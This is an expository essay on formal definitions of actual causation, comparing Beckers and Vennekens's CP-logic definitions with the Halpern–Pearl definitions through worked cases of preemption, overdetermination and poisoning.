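| Definition | Without Suzy's throw | Without Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 0 | 0 |
| BV12 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 1 | 0 |
| Hall07 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| BV07 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Production07 | 1 | 0.1 |

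BV12 and Production give the intuitive verdict. Billy's law applied after the bottle broke, so both definitions delete it, and whether the bottle breaks then depends only on Suzy. The three definitions in the right-hand column count Billy's throw as a cause, which seems wrong. They do so because the four laws have a variable for the bottle breaking but none for which stone hit it. If Suzy misses and Billy breaks the bottle, everything that happens also happened in the actual story, so this variant is a reduction, and Suzy's good aim is not necessary.

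The remedy is to give each hit its own variable, as in the structural equations for late preemption. Billy's hit is then a new event, and no reduction may contain it. Under Hall07 his figure falls to 0, while Suzy's stays at 0.2. But this puts the order of arrival back into the laws, which Vennekens wanted to avoid. As Beckers notes, Hall07 never refers to the order of events, so using a language that records that order has no benefit for this definition.

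BV12's use of timing also creates a problem. Beckers shows that BV12 can reject an act that passes the but-for test, using a set of laws that he admits is somewhat artificial. A committee of two can illustrate this. The committee reaches a decision if its members vote the same way, both yes or both no. The first member votes yes and the second follows suit, so there is a decision. A lobbyist's letter then arrives that would have persuaded the second member to vote yes in any case. If the first member had voted no, the second would have waited for the letter and voted yes, and there would have been no decision. The decision therefore depended on the first member's vote. But BV12 deletes the law about the letter because the letter came too late. Without that law, a no from the first member leads to a no from the second, so there is a decision either way and the first member's vote is not a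 cause. The same rule correctly excludes Billy's late stone, but here it removes the law that makes the decision depend on the first member's vote.

### Simple stories

Hall07 differs slightly from the rule Hall proposed. Under his rule, C is a cause if E depends on C in at least one reduction. A faithful translation would therefore have to check each reduction, but Hall07 uses a single revised set of laws instead. Beckers and Vennekens prove that if C is a cause under Hall's rule, it is also a cause under Hall07. They prove the converse only for *simple* stories, so in other stories Hall07 may count causes that Hall's rule excludes.

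A story is simple if the laws that are not necessary can vary freely. More exactly, for every reduction that includes C and E, and every chance law in it that is not necessary, it must be possible to change that law's outcome, leave everything before it as it was, and still complete a reduction that includes C and E.

The paper's example of a story that is not simple has one cause acting through two routes. C is certain to happen. It produces A with probability p and B with probability q, and either A or B is enough for E. A fire that can reach a house along the fence or over the roof has this structure. In the actual story it does both. Neither route is necessary, because either one alone would burn the house down. But if the fire has already failed to spread along the fence, the house burns down only if the fire comes over the roof. The second law is not free to vary, so the story is not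 simple.

Hall07 still gives the right answer about the fire, since neither route opens without it, but it can wrongly count irrelevant events as causes. Suppose somebody coughs while Suzy and Billy are throwing. In every reduction in which the bottle breaks, at least one stone is on target, so the breaking never depends on the cough, and the cough is not a cause under Hall's own rule. Hall07, however, treats whether each stone hits as a matter of chance, because neither law is necessary by itself. If we remove the cough, both stones miss with probability 0.02. Because that is greater than zero, Hall07 counts the cough as a cause of the broken bottle.

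Beckers and Vennekens knew that a further condition could close the gap. They say they left it out because all of Hall's examples and all the classic cases, including late preemption, are simple. Late preemption is simple if a thrown stone is certain to hit. But the story they use to introduce CP-logic, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, is not simple, even when Suzy's throw is the candidate cause. Anyone applying Hall07 to laws that involve chance should check for simplicity first, or go back to examining the reductions.

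### Chance, omissions and degrees

Hall's definitions covered only deterministic laws, and the framework extends them to laws that involve chance. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) says that very few studies address causation in nondeterministic systems. Beckers has since moved away from CP-logic, and his 2025 definition uses a nondeterministic generalisation of Pearl's causal models.

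The framework also covers omissions. To test whether the absence of an event was a cause, we add a law that makes the event happen and see whether the effect might disappear. An absence can also be an effect, and Vennekens dates it to the moment the event becomes impossible. He applies this to an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard then adds an antidote, and the victim drinks the coffee and survives. The assassin's decision had already made the death impossible, so the antidote came too late to count as a cause of the survival.

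Redundant omissions are harder to handle. Beckers discusses Hitchcock's example of a patient who needs two doses of medicine to survive, each held by a different doctor. Both doctors withhold their dose, and the patient dies. Most people would say that each doctor's refusal was a cause, but under BV12 and Hall07, neither was, because one dose would not have saved the patient. BV12 can handle two bullets by deleting the law for whichever strikes second, since each bullet has its own law, but a dose that nobody gives has no separate law to delete.

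The framework leaves out the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the most influential in the field. Beckers and Vennekens say that they could not feasibly cover every approach in one paper, and that they chose Hall's work because it is refined, influential and representative of the counterfactual tradition. The Halpern–Pearl definitions are also technically hard to include. They keep every mechanism in the model and neutralise the unwanted ones by setting other variables to chosen values. In the first two versions, though not in Halpern's 2015 version, those values can differ from the actual ones. The framework's procedure can fix a law at its actual outcome, leave it to chance or delete it, but it cannot impose an outcome that never occurred. The Halpern–Pearl definitions also require a search through many choices of variables to set, and the cough example shows what can go wrong when a single set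 of laws replaces that search.

The procedure also produces a number, which Beckers and Vennekens suggest using to rank causes by importance. Under Production the number is always 0 or 1, because every law that remains has a fixed outcome. Values in between can come only from laws that the definition leaves to chance. Under Dependence and BV12, these are laws that never applied in the story, such as those governing a backup. An assassin with an incompetent backup therefore scores higher than one with a competent backup, even if the two assassins do the same thing. The score is useful for deciding whether stopping the assassin is worthwhile, but it is a strange measure of what the assassin did.

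*A general framework for defining and extending actual causation using CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2016) extends the definition to account for what is normal, developing an idea of Halpern and Hitchcock's. Beckers's thesis illustrates the extension with a receptionist who runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Both acts were needed to cause the shortage, but only assistants are allowed to take pens, and people are much more inclined to name the professor as the cause. The extended definition multiplies the original score, which is 1 for both people, by the probability that the act would not have happened if everyone had followed the rules. The professor should never take pens, so that probability is 1 and the professor's score stays at 1. The rules allow the assistant to take a pen, which happens with probability 0.8, so the assistant's score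 drops to 0.2.

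## One poisoning, four answers

Beckers and Vennekens illustrate their framework with a murder. Assassin poisons a man's meal, and the man dies just before dessert. A second person, Murderer, has separately poisoned the dessert. If Assassin had not acted, a third person, Backup, might have acted in his place. Did Assassin cause the death?

The story combines early preemption of Backup with late preemption of Murderer. The laws are

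1. (Assassin : p) ←
2. (Murderer : q) ←
3. (Backup : r) ← ¬Assassin
4. Dies ← Assassin
5. Dies ← Backup
6. Dies ← Murderer

Here p is the probability that Assassin poisons the meal, q is the probability that Murderer poisons the dessert, and r is the probability that Backup steps in if Assassin does not. Any of these three acts is certain to kill.

In the actual story, laws 1 and 2 both led to a poisoning, and the man died through law 4. Law 6 then applied but had no effect because he was already dead. Assassin's act prevented laws 3 and 5 from applying.

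### Assassin

Under each definition, we remove Assassin's act and calculate the probability that the man survives. The last column assumes q = 0.5 and r = 0.2. The second column omits laws that don't involve chance, because fixing them makes no difference.

| Definition | Chance laws fixed | Laws ignored | Man survives with probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1, 2 | 3, 5, 6 | 1 | 1 |
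| BV12 | 1, 2 | 6 | 1 − r | 0.8 |
| Hall07 | 1 | None | (1 − r)(1 − q) | 0.4 |
| Dependence | 1, 2 | None | 0 | 0 |

The production definition excludes laws 3 and 5 because they never applied, and law 6 because it came too late. Without those laws, nothing else can kill the man, so he is certain to survive.

BV12 also leaves out law 6, which had not yet applied when the man died. It keeps laws 3 and 5, because by then they could no longer apply. Without Assassin, Backup steps in with probability r, and if Backup doesn't, the man survives.

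Hall07 ignores nothing but fixes only law 1. If we take Murderer out of the story, Assassin still kills the man and nothing new happens, so the result is a reduction. Murderer's act is therefore not necessary, and Hall07 leaves it to chance again. The man survives only if neither Backup nor Murderer acts, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. (The paper's comment on this result describes it as the probability that the victim will die, but that is a slip.)

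Under Dependence, Murderer's poisoning of the dessert stays fixed and law 6 stays in force. The man is certain to die, so Assassin is not a cause at all.

The other two definitions in the earlier grid add no new answers. BV07 gives 1 − r and Production07 gives 1, because Murderer's choice can affect the result only through law 6, which both ignore.

### Murderer

The paper does the calculation only for Assassin. Doing it for Murderer is a useful check, because the man never ate the dessert and the answer should be 0. Production, BV12 and Dependence all give 0. They hold Assassin's act fixed and keep law 4, so the man dies whatever Murderer does.

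Hall07 gives a different answer. Suppose neither Assassin nor Backup acts, and Murderer's poison kills the man. Everything that happens in this variant also happened in the actual story, so the variant is a reduction, and Assassin's act is not necessary. Hall07 therefore leaves both Assassin and Backup to chance, so without Murderer the man survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − r).

This makes Murderer a cause of a death that his poison had nothing to do with. If p is 0.5, he scores 0.4, the same as Assassin. If p is 0.1, he scores 0.72, so he becomes the more important cause only because Assassin was unlikely to act. The story is not simple in the technical sense when Murderer is the candidate, but that isn't the source of the error. Hall's own rule also counts Murderer as a cause, because the death depends on him in the variant just described.

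As with Billy's stone, the laws leave out a crucial fact, in this case that the dessert went uneaten. We can replace law 6 with two laws that include it:

Eaten ← ¬Assassin ∧ ¬Backup
Dies ← Murderer ∧ Eaten.

Now if Assassin does nothing, either Backup acts or the man eats the dessert. Neither actually happened, so no reduction leaves Assassin out. Hall07 therefore holds Assassin's act fixed, and Murderer's score drops to 0, as it should.

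Unfortunately, this repair changes what BV12 implies about Assassin. His act made it impossible for the man to eat the dessert, so BV12 now keeps the two new laws, just as it keeps Backup's. Without Assassin, either Backup kills the man or the man survives to eat a dessert that Murderer has certainly poisoned, so Assassin's score falls from 1 − r to 0.

| Definition | Assassin, six laws | Assassin, with Eaten | Murderer, six laws | Murderer, with Eaten |
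|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BV12 | 1 − r | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall07 | (1 − r)(1 − q) | (1 − r)(1 − q) | (1 − p)(1 − r) | 0 |
| Dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sets of laws describe the same dinner. Production and Dependence each give the same results under both sets, but the two definitions in between give results that change with the set used.

### Two poisons at once

Now suppose that Murderer puts his poison in the meal as well, that both poisons take effect at the same moment, and that there is no Backup. This is symmetric overdetermination. Beckers's thesis tells such a story twice, once in each order, but Beckers and Vennekens give simultaneous causes a law of their own, in addition to the separate laws:

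Dies ← Assassin ∧ Murderer.

They admit that this law looks redundant, but it matters to any definition that takes account of timing. In the story, the joint law kills the man before the two separate laws apply.

Under Production and BV12, the separate laws don't count. Without Assassin, the joint law cannot apply either, so the man survives and Assassin scores 1. Hall07 leaves Murderer's action to chance and gives 1 − q, or 0.5 in the example. Dependence gives 0, since Murderer's poison is certain to kill. Murderer's scores are the same with p in place of q.

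The equal treatment comes from the joint law. Without it, one of the separate laws would have to apply first, and the poisoner whose law applied second would score 0 under Production and BV12.

Bringing Backup back into the story lowers Assassin's score under BV12 to 1 − r, or 0.8, but leaves Murderer's at 1, because Backup is ready to replace only Assassin. This difference is odd, since the two men have done the same thing with the same result.

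### Which question does each definition answer?

Beckers and Vennekens do not pick a winner. They prefer to think of the four results as answers to different questions, each useful in some context. They also describe what each definition allows to happen in the imagined world without Assassin's act:

- Production allows only events that led to the death, and they must happen as they actually did. It tells us who brought the death about.
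- BV12 also allows events that those events prevented. It tells us what the act forestalled.
- Hall07 allows any event, provided that the events essential to the death do not happen differently. It tells us what hung on the act once we set the extras aside.
- Dependence allows any event, provided that whatever actually happened does not happen differently. It tells us whether Assassin could have averted the death by holding back.

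The possible uses the paper mentions are determining responsibility, understanding Assassin's state of mind and minimising the chance of murders. It doesn't match them to definitions, but we can try to do so using the example.

Suppose a police officer knows the three probabilities before the dinner and can arrest one person. If she arrests Assassin, the man survives with probability (1 − r)(1 − q). If she arrests Murderer, he survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − r). These are Hall07's scores under the original six laws. Hall07's score for Murderer is therefore correct as advice about whom to arrest, even though it is wrong about who killed the man.

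Assassin's state of mind depends on what he knew. If he knew about Backup but not about Murderer, he would have thought refusing gave the man a 1 − r chance of survival, which is BV12's figure. If he also knew about the dessert, he would have thought refusing was pointless, which is Dependence's answer.

Responsibility seems closest to Production. Beckers and Vennekens note in a later paper, *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, that production resembles the ethical notion of responsibility, because ethical judgements mostly concern what happened rather than what could have happened.

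So people ask different questions about a death like this one, and we can answer them with the four numbers, but it is less clear that all four questions are about actual causation. The officer's question has the same answer even if everyone stays at home and the man dies of old age. In this example, Hall07 holds fixed only Assassin's act from the actual story, and then removes it. Beckers and Vennekens later raise a similar worry about one reading of the Halpern–Pearl definitions. They argue that a test that may ignore Billy's actual accuracy "blurs the distinction between general and actual causation".

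BV12 has a different problem. If it is about what Assassin's act forestalled, it should count the eating of the dessert, because a dead man can't eat. The six laws omit this fact, which is the only reason BV12 gives 1 − r instead of 0. If the laws included it, BV12 and Dependence would agree about Assassin, and the four answers would become three.

### The case for more than one concept

The two extreme answers are the easiest to reconcile. A detective can say, without contradicting herself, that Assassin killed the man and that the man would have died that evening anyway. Hall defended this split between production and dependence in 2004, before bringing both under one test with his 2007 rule.

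Hall supports the split by showing that the two relations help answer different questions. Billy runs to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window, but he trips, and the window breaks. If someone asks what led up to the breaking, the answer is Suzy's throw, and mentioning Billy's fall would be strange. But his fall is the right answer to why the window broke *given that he set out to stop her*, and replying that Suzy threw a rock would be misleading. The difference is easy to miss because "Why did the window break?" can mean either question.

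His other example is the persistence of an object through time. For an electron now to be the same electron as one a moment ago, the earlier stage must help to produce the later one. It isn't enough that the earlier stage prevented something that would have prevented the later one. The later stage also needn't depend on the earlier one, since it is still the same electron even if a backup process would have put an electron in the same place anyway.

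One objection to having two concepts of causation is that we should assume a word has one meaning unless forced to think otherwise. Hall replies that this confuses a good way to search with a reason to believe. Someone who has lost their keys in a half-lit room should look first in the bright, tidy part because that search is quick, not because the keys are more likely to be there. Hall also doesn't mind whether he has found two concepts of causation or two kinds of causation. A woman can be a child's mother by supplying the DNA, by carrying the pregnancy or by bringing the child up, and he doesn't know whether that makes three concepts of motherhood. He cares that production and dependence have different criteria and need different analyses.

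A harder objection is that the distinction is real but dependence is not causation at all. Hall has some sympathy for this, but he replies that dependence has a role in explanations and decisions. He also sees no other way to make sense of causation by omissions. For example, if a doctor fails to give an antidote and the patient dies, the failure does not produce anything.

De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, assess the methods used in this debate. They find Hall's case sound because he aims to describe how people use the word "cause" and accepts counterexamples drawn from that usage, even against his own view. They are more critical of Phil Dowe, who defends a single concept of causation based on physical processes. Dowe rejects rival theories when they clash with everyday judgements, but when his own theory excludes omissions,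 he concludes that ordinary people are mistaken to treat them as real causes. De Vreese and Weber add that none of this shows that Hall is right.

### The case for one concept

In their later paper, Beckers and Vennekens moved towards a single concept of causation, which lies between dependence and production. They hold that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, while production is necessary but not sufficient. They still treat all three relations as useful, with production answering "How?", dependence answering "What if?" and causation answering "Why?". Hall's window is an awkward case for this division because a single "Why?" has two good answers there.

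Others want unity for different reasons. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is a single causal "stuff" in the world and two levels of discourse about it, which would preserve what is right about Hall's distinction without dividing causation itself. Henne, in *One Concept of Causation with Paul Henne*, argues from empirical work on causal judgement that people have just one concept of causation, a counterfactual one. Strevens's proposal is about the structure of reality and Henne's is about the human mind, so either could be true without the other. Henne's would also eliminate the concept that Hall regards as the more central of his two.

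People who agree about who put what in which dish can still disagree about what caused the poisoning, though they may seem to be arguing only over the word "cause". Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, compare this with two people who agree on all the biochemistry but disagree about whether viruses are alive. They think it hasty to assume that every such dispute is empty. Even a dispute about words can be worth having, because sorting things well improves our explanations.

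They also describe a way to avoid the dispute, which bears on the claim about different questions. Someone who likes the but-for test could stipulate that "cause" means counterfactual dependence. Cases of preemption would then no longer be counterexamples, since nobody can refute a stipulation. But critics could still object that the new definition draws a useless distinction or misses a valuable one. The same applies to Hall07 and Murderer. We can defend the definition by saying that it addresses a separate question, but then we have to show that somebody needs that question answered. The police officer does, though she could get her answer from the original laws without any definition of actual causation.

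### Can a definition be right?

Joseph Halpern has revised the Halpern–Pearl definition more than once. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), he says that ideally he would prove that one version is correct, but "I know of no way to argue convincingly" for such a claim. He writes that the best we can hope for is to show that a definition is useful. As a first step, he proves that all three versions count every but-for cause as a cause.

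He still recommends his new version over others because it is simpler, handles several problem cases better and makes causes easier to compute. These are reasons to choose among definitions meant to do the same job. Assassin's four scores are harder to rank this way, because a definition that is useful to the police officer may be no use to a judge.

Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, argues that this point is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve the concept of actual causation by asking what it is for. People use causal claims both to find good targets for intervention and to assign responsibility, and Fischer argues that such goals can demand conflicting changes to the concept. Fischer's *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* accordingly distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causation, on the grounds that three concepts guide action better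 than one. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) surveys the main theories and reaches a compatible conclusion: none gives a complete reductive analysis, but some help to separate several useful concepts, and some can complement each other.

Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, raises a more radical doubt by questioning whether there is always an objective fact about whether one event caused another. The shift in BV12's score for Assassin, from 0.8 to 0 with one extra variable, might seem to support him. Hall and Paul would disagree. They accept that a model may show only part of the world's causal structure, but reject the idea that the structure itself depends on the model. Their example is research on hiring, which suggests that employers are less likely to interview women whose applications reveal that they have children than men with identical applications. It would not help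 to be told that the choice of model determines whether motherhood causes this discrimination, because we would want the model that gets the causes right.

The dinner fits their view fairly well. The fuller set of laws is better because it includes the fact, missing from the six laws, that the man could not eat the dessert once the meal had killed him. Better laws correct Hall07's mistake about Murderer and BV12's omission of the dessert. They do not reduce the gap between Production's 1 and Dependence's 0, because both are correct: Assassin killed the man and could not have saved him by holding back. A rule that makes punishment depend on whether Assassin "caused" the death still has to specify which of these facts "caused" refers to.

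## The Halpern–Pearl definitions: holding part of what happened fixed

In the trainee assassin's case, the death depends on the trainee's shot once we hold fixed that the supervisor did not fire. More generally, an effect that does not depend on an act may depend on it once we hold some other facts fixed. Halpern and Pearl built their definitions on this idea, which Hitchcock and Yablo also used.

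The idea needs a limit on which facts we may hold fixed. As Halpern and Pearl explain, Yablo saw that without one, any event counts as a cause of any other. Suppose that a man sneezed in Paris and a bridge collapsed in Peru. Then either both events happened or neither did. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose the man had not sneezed, the bridge would not have collapsed. Yablo proposed allowing only facts that are natural enough. Halpern and Pearl object that naturalness is largely subjective and hard to put into a formal model. They allow us only to hold variables at particular values, which rules out the fact about the sneeze and the bridge.

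Hitchcock's 2001 definition picks out one path from the act to the effect and freezes every variable off that path at its actual value. The act is a cause if the effect then depends on it. Halpern shows that this definition can reject an act that passes the but-for test. For example, suppose a fire reaches a house both along the fence and over the roof. If we trace the path along the fence, we freeze the flames on the roof, and the house burns even if nobody starts the fire. The house also burns if we trace the path over the roof and freeze the flames on the fence. By this definition, then, starting the fire did not cause the house to burn. The Halpern–Pearl definitions avoid this result by letting us freeze any set of variables, including none.

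### The modified definition

There are three versions, and the latest, Halpern's modified definition of 2015, is the simplest. In it, X = x can be one event or several taken together. X = x is a cause of an effect when

1. X = x and the effect both actually happened;
2. there are a set W of other variables and an alternative value x′ such that, if we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values, the effect does not happen; and
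3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The set W, its values and x′ together form the *witness*. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

For the trainee, the witness holds B, the supervisor's shot, at 0. Under do(C = 0, B = 0) no bullet flies and the victim lives, so the trainee's shot is a cause. For Suzy, we hold fixed that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. Under do(ST = 0, BH = 0) neither stone hits and the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the shattering would depend on it only if we held SH at 0. Suzy's stone did hit, and the definition lets us hold variables only at their actual values. Halpern motivates this approach by the way people argue. They say that Suzy broke the bottle because her stone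 hit it and Billy's didn't.

### What the earlier versions allow

The original definition of 2001 and the updated one of 2005 let W take values that it never had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we can suppose that Billy did not throw. But we can also suppose that Suzy did not throw, which makes the shattering depend on Billy's throw, so both definitions add a further test. With the candidate cause in place and W at its supposed values, the effect must still happen even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because the bottle stays whole if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and we return BH to its actual value of 0.

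The updated version is stricter because the effect must also occur when we make only some of the supposed changes to W. The modified version needs no such test because it holds every variable in W at its actual value. If the candidate cause also has its actual value, nothing has changed, so the effect still occurs.

The versions disagree about symmetric overdetermination. The assassins' only equation is V = A1 ∨ A2. The two earlier versions let us suppose that the second assassin did not shoot. The death then depends on the first shot, which is enough to bring it about, so the first shot is a cause. The modified version does not let us set A2 to 0 while testing A1 alone, so we have to change both shots at once.

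| Version | Values W may take | Further test | First shot alone | Both shots together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | Effect survives all the supposed changes | Cause | Not minimal |
| Updated (2005) | Any | Effect survives any selection of them | Cause | Not minimal |
| Modified (2015) | Actual only | None needed | Part of a cause | Cause |

Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a full cause under the other two. He also sees an advantage in how the modified definition distinguishes two shots that were both needed to kill the victim from two that were each enough, which the earlier versions treat alike. If the victim would have survived a single bullet, each shot passes the but-for test and is a cause by itself rather than only part of one.

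Allowing other values to be supposed can change which events count as causes. In one example, a company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause. Under the earlier versions, the verdict on the second company depends on what the first could have dumped. If the first could have dumped 50 kilograms, the second is a cause, because those 50 would not have killed the fish without the second company's 60. The second is not a cause if the first could have dumped only 0 or 100 kilograms.

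### "Did I cause it?"

Under the earlier versions of the definition, each of the two assassins caused the death. Under the modified version, neither caused it individually, but they caused it together, and each one's shot was part of the cause. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. Beckers, applying the definition to responsibility, counts any member of a joint cause as a cause. Both assassins then meet the causal condition for responsibility, which neither would meet if only the whole joint cause counted. Anyone who bases a rule on the modified definition therefore has to specify whether being part of a cause is enough.

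Larger groups raise the same issue. Suppose a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. If eight of the winner's supporters had switched sides, the result would have been 9 to 10. Any eight of them are therefore a joint cause of the win, so each of the 17 is part of a cause, but the two opponents are not. The earlier versions count each of the 17 as a full cause, but they also wrongly count the two opponents as causes if there is a third candidate for whom nobody votes. This is because they allow us to suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, leaving the winner with nine votes. If one opponent had then also voted for the third candidate, the result would have been a tie.

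Counting parts of causes still leaves out some people who seem responsible. Beckers quotes an example from Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. With one follower, the equations are F = L and V = L ∨ F, where L is the leader's shot, F is the follower's, and V is the victim's death. If the leader had not shot, the follower would not have shot either, so the leader's shot passes the but-for test alone. The pair of shots therefore fails the minimality condition, and the follower's shot is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". The earlier versions do count the follower's shot as a cause, because they allow us to suppose that the leader doesn't shoot but the follower still does.

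More detailed models can restore the missing causes. Halpern adds variables for the different ways an effect can come about. For the assassins, these could be a wound from the first bullet alone, a wound from the second alone and a wound from both. Both bullets hit, so neither single-bullet wound occurred. If we hold their absence fixed and remove either shot, the victim lives, so each shot is now a full cause. The follower becomes a cause in the same way.

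Halpern considers this a feature, because including such variables shows that we care how the death came about. But he accepts that if the only such variable in the model is for a wound from the second bullet alone, the first shot is a cause and the second is not even part of one. Each assassin's lawyer could propose the model that clears her client. The variables also have to stand for real, separate events. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* warns against variables whose values are logically related, and "the second assassin fired and the first did not" would only restate the values of the two shots.

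### The loaded gun

Halpern and Pearl updated their original definition because of an example from Hopkins and Pearl. There are two ways for a prisoner to die: B can fire a gun that A has loaded for him, or C can load and fire a gun of his own. In the event, A loads the gun, B holds back, and C shoots. With D for the death,

D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C,

and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1.

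Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. A's loading the gun did not cause the death, but the original definition counts it as a cause. It lets us suppose that B shot and C did not, and the death then depends on whether A loaded the gun. The updated definition rules this out because the prisoner must also die if we suppose only that C did not shoot. He would live, since B did not shoot either. The modified definition rules it out more directly: when we test A's action alone, we cannot suppose that B shot, because he did not.

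Beckers changes one detail. Now C shoots only if B does not, so C = ¬B. The actual events are the same as before, but A's loading becomes part of a cause. To see why, change A and B together:

- Under do(A = 0, B = 1), B pulls the trigger of an empty gun, C therefore holds fire, and the prisoner lives.
- Under do(A = 0) alone, C still shoots and the prisoner dies.
- Under do(B = 1) alone, B fires the loaded gun and the prisoner dies.

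The pair "A loaded and B did not shoot" is therefore a minimal cause. By Halpern's theorem, the loading is also a full cause under both earlier versions, including the updated version, which Halpern and Pearl designed to exclude it.

This verdict has some merit, because once the gun was loaded, the prisoner was going to die whatever B did, whereas with an empty gun B could have saved him by pulling the trigger. But the fatal bullet came from C's gun, and Beckers thinks the reasons for clearing A apply just as well here. A defender of the modified definition might reply that the loading is only part of a cause, but that reply would also clear the two assassins, since each of their shots is also only part of a cause.

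### Worlds that break the model's own laws

Halpern and Pearl test for dependence in circumstances they call *structural contingencies*, where some mechanisms break down while the background conditions stay the same. The equations alone could never produce some of these circumstances, whatever the starting conditions. In Suzy's case, for example, Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and nothing gets in the way, yet his stone does not hit it.

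Such worlds can also lead to wrong verdicts. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote, there would have been no poison and the victim would still have survived. But all three versions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, because the victim dies if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote.

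The table gives the world in which the effect fails to happen in each case under the modified definition.

| Candidate | Held fixed | World used in the test | Can the equations produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assassins' shots | Nothing | Neither shoots | Yes |
| Trainee's shot | Supervisor does not fire | A ready supervisor does nothing when the trainee fails to shoot | No |
| Suzy's throw | Billy's stone does not hit | Billy's perfect throw does not hit an intact bottle | No |
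| A's loading and B's restraint | Nothing | B pulls the trigger of an empty gun, and C holds fire | Yes |
| Antidote | Poison in the coffee | The assassin adds poison without the antidote | No |

Banning worlds that break the equations would therefore not help, because it would remove the right verdicts on the trainee and Suzy along with the wrong one on the antidote, and it would not change the verdict on A's loading. The earlier versions can avoid such worlds for the trainee and Suzy by supposing that the supervisor was not ready or that Billy stayed at home. The modified version instead holds variables at their actual values, which breaks an equation in these cases. This method also makes the railway engineer's flip a cause of the train's arrival if the model has a variable for each track.

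### The appeal to normality

Another way to exclude unwanted worlds is to rank all worlds by how normal they are. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* gives each world a number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. A witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one.

The paper tests this on the case where the assassin decides not to poison the coffee and the bodyguard then adds a needless antidote. The updated definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival because it allows us to suppose that there was poison. The proposed ranking gives 0 to worlds with neither substance in the coffee, 1 to worlds with one of them and 2 to worlds with both. The paper concludes that the antidote is no longer a cause. But under this ranking, the actual world, with only the antidote, ties with the world that has only the poison, and the rule admits ties, so the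 antidote still counts as a cause. The paper's conclusion follows only if poison is less normal than an antidote.

Halpern later used an ordering in which some worlds are not comparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. He applied it to the same story, where the modified definition makes the antidote part of a cause. The world with only the poison is arguably not comparable with the actual world, so it does not count as a witness.

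The two kinds of ordering give different results for Beckers's variant. If loading a gun for a killing and pulling a trigger are both abnormal acts, the actual world contains two, A's loading and C's shot, while the witness world contains only one, B's pull of the trigger. If we count abnormal acts, the witness world is more normal, and A's loading stays part of a cause. But if we call the worlds incomparable because different people commit the abnormal acts, A's loading is no longer part of a cause.

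Normality can also exclude too much. Halpern rejects the witness that would make the antidote a cause of the poisoning it prompted, because in that witness the assassin adds poison even without the antidote, "directly contradicting the story". But Suzy's witness contradicts her story just as directly, since Billy's perfect throw fails to hit an intact bottle, and the modified definition has no other kind of witness for her. To keep her as a cause, we have to count Billy's failure to hit as normal enough and the assassin's change of plan as too abnormal. That may be defensible, since people do miss, but the equations give no basis for it.

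*Actual causation and the art of modeling* concedes that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every possible witness. But it argues that there are recognised grounds for calling something normal, including statistical frequency, moral rules, institutional policies and the proper working of organs and machines. Courts also have standards, such as the conduct of a reasonable person. The two sides in a dispute can use these to argue for an ordering, although, according to the paper, they may not always agree on one.

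### Recent extensions and uses

Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, restate the modified definition without structural equations. An event A is a cause of B if, for some true statement C, B would not have happened had A not happened and C still been true. A must still be minimal. This version works in any framework that has counterfactuals, including Lewis's possible worlds, and it allows causes and effects that involve beliefs or "either–or" statements.

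The results depend on which statements can serve as C. Halpern and Pass prove that if C may only list the actual values of variables, their definition agrees exactly with the modified one in causal models. If C may also be an "either–or" statement, Billy can become a cause again. Suppose we remove Billy's throw and hold fixed only the fact that at least one of the two stones did not hit the bottle. Their rule for causal models then allows Suzy's stone to be one that fails to hit, and the bottle stays whole. If such statements are unrestricted, everything that happened becomes a cause of everything else, which is the problem Yablo found.

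Some differences between the new definition and the modified one are intentional. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code, but he runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause because *some* code would have stopped the explosion. Under the new definition in a possible-worlds framework, if C may only list actual values, the verdict depends on what Bob would have entered had he stayed. Running away is a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have guessed wrong. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable, although they think the modified definition's verdict is better when the code has only one digit.

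Their framework also permits backtracking. If neither child throws in the closest world where Billy doesn't throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw, so his throw counts as a cause. Adding the background conditions to C prevents this result.

In practice, the main difficulty is finding a witness. With 30 other variables, there are more than a billion sets of variables to try holding fixed. Halpern proved that checking whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every model. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) replace the exhaustive search with random sampling in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*.

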